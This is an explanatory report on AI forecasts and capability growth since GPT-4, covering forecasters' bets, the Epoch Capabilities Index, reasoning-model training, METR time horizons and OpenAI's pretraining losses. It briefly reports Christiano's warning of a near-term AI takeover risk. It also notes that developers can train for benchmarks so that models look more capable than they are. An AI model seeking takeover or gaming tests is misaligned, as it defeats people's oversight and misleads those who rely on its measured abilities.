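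The economist Bryan Caplan bet Barnett that AI would not be able to pass Caplan's exams by 2029. In early 2025 Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. Barnett had conceded a different bet, in which he was the sceptic.

Some sceptics bet on the AI business and not on the technology. In 2025 Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt needed at least two of three things to happen:

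- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The bet is formally open, but Remmelt has almost certainly lost. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and that it had added a few billion more in January. Share prices could fall a long way without meeting any of the bet's three conditions, so the definition of a crash matters a great deal. At 5 to 1, Remmelt needed only a 17% chance of winning to break even, so he may not have thought a crash was likely.

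### The ledger

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022 | At most one of seven milestones | 1 January 2026 | Published results | Wrong |
| Christiano, before GPT-4 | Under 8% chance of Olympiad gold | End of 2025 | Gold under contest conditions | It happened; score above 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky, before GPT-4 | Over 16% chance of the same | End of 2025 | Same | It happened; score below 0.71 |
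| Chen, March 2023 | GPT-5 finishes training | End of 2023 | A finished model | Wrong |
| Chen, March 2023 | OpenAI expects GPT-5 to be AGI | None | No definition of AGI | Untestable |
| OpenAI, as Bourne reported, March 2023 | GPT-4.5 arrives in September or October | October 2023 | Release | Wrong |
| Ng, April 2023 | A journey of 30 to 50 years | 2053 to 2073 | AGI, loosely defined | Open |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in five to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | General intelligence above a person's | Open |
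| OpenAI, May 2023 | "Conceivable" that AI exceeds experts in most domains | May 2033 | No probability given | Untestable |
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model seems like an educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Conversation | Right, in Patel's judgment |
| Amodei, August 2023 | 50% chance of a serious bioweapons risk | Mid-2026 | Expert assessment | 0.25 either way |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 10% chance of machines beating people at every task | End of 2027 | Better and cheaper than workers | Open |
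| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 50% chance of AI proving theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Such a proof | It happened in 2026, 19 years early |
| Musk, early 2024 | Superintelligence within a year | Early 2025 | AI far beyond people | Wrong |
| Hinton, early 2024 | 50% chance of AI smarter than people | 2044 | As above | Open |

Forecasters erred in both directions, so it is hard to say that they were generally too excited or too cautious. People who predicted the next model's release or promised superintelligence within a year were too early, while people who expected exam and mathematics results to take several more years were too late.

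### Where some of the forecasters stood in 2026

Hinton said in 2025 that AI had developed faster than he expected and that AGI could arrive in ten years or less, Fortune reported. In a firmer prediction in June 2026, he expected AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and thought AI comparable to Einstein might take up to 20 years (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei's later forecasts were more precise and are much easier to test than his 2023 remarks. He told Patel he was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, and gave roughly even odds of it arriving in one to three. He didn't believe AI was already basically at AGI. The first results will come in by early 2029.

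Christiano had given AI less than an 8% chance of Olympiad gold. In November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *Sock puppets*. He gave no probability, so the warning can't be assigned a Brier score. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published the same month, Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

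## When did a model better than GPT-4 arrive?

No model overtook GPT-4 in 2023, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it by a negligible margin in February 2024, and clearly better models came out between June and September 2024. The rumour that OpenAI would finish GPT-5 by the end of 2023 was wrong, and no model with that name came out until August 2025.

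### What companies were training during the proposed pause

A six-month pause starting on 22 March 2023 would have ended in late September. On 13 April, Altman spoke by video at an MIT event, where the AI researcher Lex Fridman asked him about the pause letter. Altman complained that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo. He called the letter "sort of silly" in that sense.

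OpenAI was still improving its models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), Altman also said that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues left out of the letter calling for a pause. The letter was too vague to show whether a pause would have covered that work.

Altman's statement about GPT-5 fits the later evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5, its next much larger model, probably began in May 2024. That would be 13 months after he spoke and about eight months after the pause would have ended.

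The pause would more likely have stopped Google. By June 2023, its new Google DeepMind team was developing a model called Gemini, according to an update to the same article in The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took $5.0 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, about 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. Google released a smaller version that December, so it was very probably training Gemini for at least part of the six months.

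Anthropic's timeline is less clear. It released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. If Anthropic had tested Claude 3 Opus for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it would have finished training the model in about July 2023, but it may well have spent less time on testing.

The letter was probably right that some developer was training a stronger system or soon would be, but the early draft named the wrong company. If everyone had observed the pause, it would have held back Google more than OpenAI, which was ahead and was not training GPT-5.

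### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Finding when a better model arrived requires a scale that covers both old and new models. Older and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks, because a benchmark stops being useful once most new models score close to 100%. The ECI places them on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

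Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so an increase in ability from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same increase raises the expected score from 39% to 59%.

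Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark results and not release dates or compute. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability.

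The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to those two. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

To see how large a point is, suppose GPT-4 should score 50% on a benchmark whose slope is somewhere between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model 0.3 points better than GPT-4 should then score 51% or 52%, and one 13 points better should score between 74% and 94%.

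The index has the same weaknesses as its component benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Companies may also report only their best results, which is partly why Epoch AI adds its own evaluations. Epoch AI revises old scores slightly as new results come in. The scores below are from September 2026 unless otherwise noted.

### The first models to pass GPT-4

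For each model, Epoch AI gives a central estimate and a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true value:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| PaLM 2-L (Google) | May 2023 | 114.7 | 106.0–127.1 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 |
| Claude Instant | August 2023 | 121.1 | 114.5–123.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
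| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |

No other developer's model scored within five points of GPT-4 during the six months of the proposed pause. OpenAI did not improve on it either. Its June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 121.9, lower than the original, though the two ranges overlap.

Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points above GPT-4, and the ranges are several points wide, so the index doesn't show which was better. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is almost as uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more clearly ahead. Its score is fixed at 130, so the uncertainty about the difference comes only from GPT-4's range. The top of that range is just above 130, which leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that GPT-4 was as good. The first models whose ranges lie entirely above GPT-4's are o1-preview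 and o1-mini, the reasoning models that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024.

GPT-4 first lost the lead at a similar time in rankings based on people's preferences. On the website Arena, users vote on which of two models better answered their prompt. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a bank's summary of the site's history, reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024. Voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability, but their votes are useful support because the ECI does not use them.

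From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or about 3 points a year. Progress was faster afterward. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for longer than any later model has, and that o1 comes second with a little over three months.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that this record could mean either that GPT-4 was exceptional or that its rivals were weak compared with those that came later. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models somewhat supports the first reading. The line passes through 123 at GPT-4's release and doesn't reach GPT-4's score until mid-September 2023. By that measure, GPT-4 was about six months ahead of the trend, and other developers spent part of the quiet year that followed catching up. This estimate is rough because the line is fitted to only ten models, including GPT-4.

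### How long the next big step took

Many people who imagined a successor to GPT-4 in March 2023 had been impressed by its improvement over GPT-3.5 and expected another improvement like it. A model could be better than GPT-4 without meeting that expectation.

Epoch AI gives the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 113.0, about 13 points below GPT-4. Another gain of that size would bring the score to 139.4. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below that, and o1-preview fell short at 135.8. The full version of o1 was the first model to reach it, scoring 142.7. OpenAI released it on 17 December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4.

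The next step after GPT-4 took 644 days, about six times as long as the 104 days between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Someone who expected another 104-day gap would have looked for it by the end of June 2023.

The score for GPT-3.5 is uncertain, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. The 90% range for the June 2023 version runs from 105 to 118, and a version from November 2023 scored 118.2. In an earlier analysis that included older models, Epoch AI put the original GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8, a step of only 7 points. The first models to improve on GPT-4 by that much were o1-preview and o1-mini, released 18 months after it, so almost halving the step makes the date only three months earlier.

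The choice of starting date matters more. The same analysis dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, when OpenAI made an early version available to developers, rather than to ChatGPT's launch that November. With that starting date, a 7-point gain took 12 months before GPT-4 and 18 months after it. Progress still slowed, but much less than it seemed to people who first heard of these models through ChatGPT.

### GPT-4.5 and the reports of a stall

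OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. Yet between those releases, press reports described disappointing results from the largest new training runs, and some commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling.

A narrower claim was that larger training runs no longer helped much. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who wrote in February 2025 that "pure scaling of data and compute didn't even get us to GPT-5". He added that even "test-time compute", which means letting a model work longer before it answers, had not produced GPT-5.

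Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt at GPT-5, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than an Anthropic model from the previous October, which OpenAI would have considered "a big disaster". It was also expensive. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price for GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times the price for GPT-4o.

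OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, but one can estimate it from the hardware. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Suppose that each chip carried out $3 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 30% of its maximum. Taking values near the middle of both ranges, 63,000 chips for 122 days, gives

$$63{,}000 \times (122 \times 86{,}400) \times (3 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations.}$$

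That is about ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The lowest values in both ranges would give about four times GPT-4's compute, and the highest about 20 times.

Epoch AI has also published a much lower estimate, $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate from hardware seems more reliable, and it fits the account of Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect. In a discussion that Lockwood quotes, he said OpenAI was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one had enough chips. This required changes to the system that had trained GPT-4.

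A fair test of GPT-4.5 is whether it improved as much as one would expect from ten times the compute. OpenAI usually increases compute a hundredfold between generations, so GPT-4.5 doesn't fully show what the next generation of scaling could do.

tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* looks at the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months of each other, so differences in their performance should mostly reflect compute rather than better methods. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as predicted by extrapolating the relationship between these models' compute and benchmark scores. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points higher than GPT-4.

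People were disappointed mainly because cheaper models were already better. The full o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, scored 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that its developer trained it with $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and, if the hardware estimate is right, a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's.

GPT-4.5 also arrived roughly on OpenAI's old schedule. Its main training run probably ended in September 2024, 25 months after GPT-4's, compared with at least 27 months between GPT-3's and GPT-4's. If OpenAI had called the model GPT-5, as it may once have intended, a forecast based on the earlier interval would have been off by only a few months.

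### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, 24 points above GPT-4. By this measure it was a larger improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5, but OpenAI didn't achieve it in the way most people had expected.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 1 | 126.2 |
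| GPT-4.5 | about $2 \times 10^{26}$ | about 10 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | about 3 | 150 |

The GPT-4.5 figure is the hardware estimate above, and the other two are from Epoch AI. All three are rough. For example, the range for GPT-5 is $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$, which overlaps with plausible values for both other models. Still, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first whole-numbered GPT model to use less than the model before it.

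Epoch AI's explanation is that the new training methods for reasoning gave OpenAI more improvement per dollar. By its estimate, they let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments and more data than it had, at a time when Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own.

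According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations for pretraining to continue the earlier pattern. No developer was close to that when GPT-4.5 came out. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over $10^{26}$ operations was Grok-3, which Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 22 times its estimate for GPT-4. When GPT-5 came out, nobody had yet built a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which is what some people in 2023 may have imagined GPT-5 would be.

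GPT-5's launch went badly. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" and had brought back the previous model (Fortune, 2025). Experienced testers were not very impressed with the model itself. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the early consensus was that it was an "incremental improvement". The mathematician Daniel Litt did not find GPT-5 noticeably better for his work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find it good at predicting elections.

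These reactions are compatible with a gain of 24 points over GPT-4, because the testers were comparing GPT-5 with o3, the reasoning model they had been using. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, and it scored 147.1, only 3 points below GPT-5. The public had seen no models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but OpenAI and its rivals released many between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each a little better than the last.

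Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. By this measure, GPT-5 was a somewhat smaller step than GPT-4, but a comparable one. Someone who went straight from the GPT-4 of March 2023 to GPT-5 would have had good reason to call GPT-5 a new generation.

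### What happened to the claim that progress had stalled

The claim that progress had stalled would have been strongest in the spring of 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. The best model was then about as good as GPT-4, and nobody outside the companies could have known that the first reasoning models were a few months away. The claim became common at the end of 2024, when it was already out of date.

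The critic quoted in Fortune was right that "pure scaling" would not get OpenAI to GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But he was wrong to suggest that the newer methods might also fail, as GPT-5 came out less than six months later.

Later models have made the broader claim untenable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence on three of them, including the ECI, that progress sped up after reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed progress at a steady rate. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, which makes models easier to train. Progress may have been slower on work that is hard to check.

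The top score on the index has also risen considerably since GPT-5. GPT-5.1, a slightly improved version, ranked first when OpenAI released it in November 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page now ranks it joint 70th out of 247 models and lists the best score as 173, which is 23 points above GPT-5. That gain is nearly as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and developers made it in well under the 29 months between those two models.

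## How fast did AI progress after GPT-4, and why?

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's base models hardly improved until early 2026, so most of the gains before then came from later stages of training. The base models have also been improving quickly since about February 2026, and researchers disagree about why.

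### How developers train a reasoning model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches it to write replies that people like. Developers of reasoning models added a stage that directly rewards the model for solving hard problems, which neither of the earlier stages does. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the usual name for this stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

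The developer collects problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its working before each answer. The software marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write example solutions or read the working.

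DeepSeek, which published its method for DeepSeek-R1, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve a problem some of the time. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it.

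A reasoning model also does much more computation per answer. A language model does roughly the same amount for each token it writes, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as much computation as writing a 100-token reply. A reasoning model can use the extra tokens to try one approach, find a mistake and try another. GPT-4 couldn't do this in Bubeck's digit puzzle, where it answered immediately.

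Catching mistakes matters a great deal on long problems. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a ten-step problem without error only 35% of the time. Without knowing anything new, it could raise that to 60% by learning to catch and fix half its mistakes, or to 90% by fixing nine out of ten.

### Evidence from models with similar base models

One can check this explanation by comparing models whose base models were about equally good. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, describes some comparisons that Anthropic published in December 2026. Anthropic chose the capability index in the table, but the index's values are close to Epoch AI's.

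| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, nearly as much as it rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, even though its base model was clearly better.

Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI counts only the last as a reasoning model.

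*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. This is probably right, but comparing the two models doesn't separate the effect of the training itself from the effect of letting the model write for longer. As Epoch AI points out, developers started using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written reasoning within the same few months.

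### The Epoch Capabilities Index since June 2024

The rate of progress on the ECI depends on which models one starts and ends with:

| From | To | Points gained | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.8 | 1.27 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 20 | 1.13 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 0.84 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Best score by early December 2026 | 10.5 | under 0.5 | over 21 |

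Progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year because it included a sudden jump. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models that came before or alongside them. When o1-preview and o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. Of the 20 points gained between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, about 13 came from the faster trend after that date, 5 from the jump, and 1.5 from the slower trend over the summer. The rest came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet starting slightly below its line.

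Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5, almost exactly on the reasoning line. No model beat it for at least two months. GPT-5.6 Sol came close in July with 161.1, as did Claude Opus 5 with 161.6. The best score is now 173. Epoch AI's line, extended to 3 December, gives 168.8, with a 90% range from 165.2 to 175.0. A score of 173 is within the 90% range for any release date since late October, so it is high but doesn't yet show that the trend has changed.

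These rates can be expressed as changes in a model's odds of success, which are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.14, about midway between WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a gain of 6 points multiplies the odds by 2.3 and a gain of 14 multiplies them by 7. The second gain is "more than twice as much progress" only if one accepts the index's units, so the conclusion that progress became faster is safer than any exact ratio.

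### Did progress really speed up?

A few strong models released close together can look like an acceleration. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI checked for this by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. The simplest curve was a single straight line, meaning steady progress. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date.

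A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors on the next six months of data, then added one more model and repeated the process.

On three of the measures, the single straight line fit worse than other curves. The best fit overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Some of the other accelerating curves fit nearly as well but lead to different forecasts. Two straight lines imply that progress has settled at a faster but steady rate, while a hyperbola implies that it will keep getting faster. The data up to April 2026 weren't enough to tell which was right.

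WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the acceleration may be limited to the easily checked work that developers train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

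Epoch AI's analyses also give different dates for the start of the acceleration. In an earlier one, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that progress on METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. Taken literally, the April date would mean that reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

We doubt that the April 2024 date for the bend should be taken literally. An analysis that joins two lines end to end cannot represent a sudden jump, so it tends to put the bend too early. In Epoch AI's newer analysis, the line for reasoning models, if extended backward, would meet the other line in about February 2024, although the jump came in September. The earlier analysis also included models from before 2023, which changes the slope of the first line. Reinforcement learning may have begun to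 help before o1, but a bend at that date is weak evidence that it did.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids the arbitrary units of the ECI, since it is a length of time. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

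$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The time horizon is $h$, because the chance is exactly 50% when $t = h$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, to which METR gives a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long, not that it works for nearly five hours.

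| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | 6.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.0 months |

By these figures, GPT-5's time horizon was 45 times as long as GPT-4's, while Epoch AI's earlier comparison put it at 25 times as long. The figures probably differ because METR revised its tasks and estimates between the two comparisons.

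METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. It also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but it had data from only six models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the LessWrong forum, METR's updated figures confirmed the faster rate, with time horizons doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

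METR's time horizon estimates have become less reliable as models have improved. METR has few tasks that take people 12 hours or more, so the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on a handful of results. That estimate is more than double the one METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5, which came out ten weeks earlier, and the underlying ability seems unlikely to have improved that much in that time.

A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The same curve gives the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.6, that length is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The two used to grow at the same rate, but the 50% horizon has recently grown faster, so it may overstate the growth in the length of tasks that one can safely hand over to a model.

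In November 2026 METR produced a broader estimate for Anthropic. It found that the abilities of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

ECI scores show roughly the same pattern. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the start of the second period and ahead at the end, so some of its acceleration was catching up. The best score from any company rose by only about 15 points a year over roughly the same months.

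### What OpenAI's pretraining losses showed

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking pretraining loss, partly because benchmarks become less useful as models master them, while a model can always get a little better at predicting text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together. He described the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret.

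OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. These are some of the results, along with the typical probability that each loss implies for the correct next token:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| The level at which new mathematics began to appear | about 0.76 | 47% |
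| An unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last figure comes from a 2026 report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year. 虎嗅网 reports that when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in the company's chat threads. Anthropic's models were reaching a similar level. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude, along with about 17 million lines of computer-checked proof.

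The typical probability rose by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the models that did new mathematics. In 2023 nobody knew what such a change would bring. Yudkowsky, commenting on Pachocki's chart, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two connected lines to 13 models and leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken OpenAI almost seven years at the slower rate, compared with about one at the faster rate.

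Most of the slow decline in loss had happened by the time GPT-4 came out. OpenAI had cut the loss by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then made very little progress for almost three years. A better description of the record might be a large step, a long flat stretch and another large step.

### Why base models stood still while abilities rose

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4 but an ECI score 27 points higher. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

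OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep pretraining at roughly the same scale. A bigger model costs more to run, and reinforcement learning was giving larger gains for less money. Epoch AI believes that for GPT-5, OpenAI took a model smaller than GPT-4.5 and did as much post-training on it as it could in the time available. OpenAI was probably still getting better at pretraining, but it seems to have used much of that improvement to make models cheaper.

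In the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before March 2026.

GPT-4.5 is the only training run from that period larger than GPT-4 with a published loss. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) implies that ten times GPT-4's compute should have lowered the loss by 11%, from 0.91 to 0.81. GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. This may not reflect badly on OpenAI, because the 2020 paper derived its law from much smaller models and a different kind of text, and predicted that the curve would flatten. But the smaller improvement helps explain why a company might have preferred to spend additional money on reinforcement learning.

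GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5, according to Mowshowitz. It scored 158.7 on the ECI, compared with GPT-4.5's 137.6. So OpenAI gained about 21 points in 14 months with a base model of similar quality.

### How far to trust the loss figures

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, when it built GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. The newer tokenizer tends to use fewer, longer tokens, and a longer token is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is just as good.

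If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, which would be a real improvement. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, base models may have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the published figures show. But the tokenizer change can't explain the fall in 2026, which came two years later.

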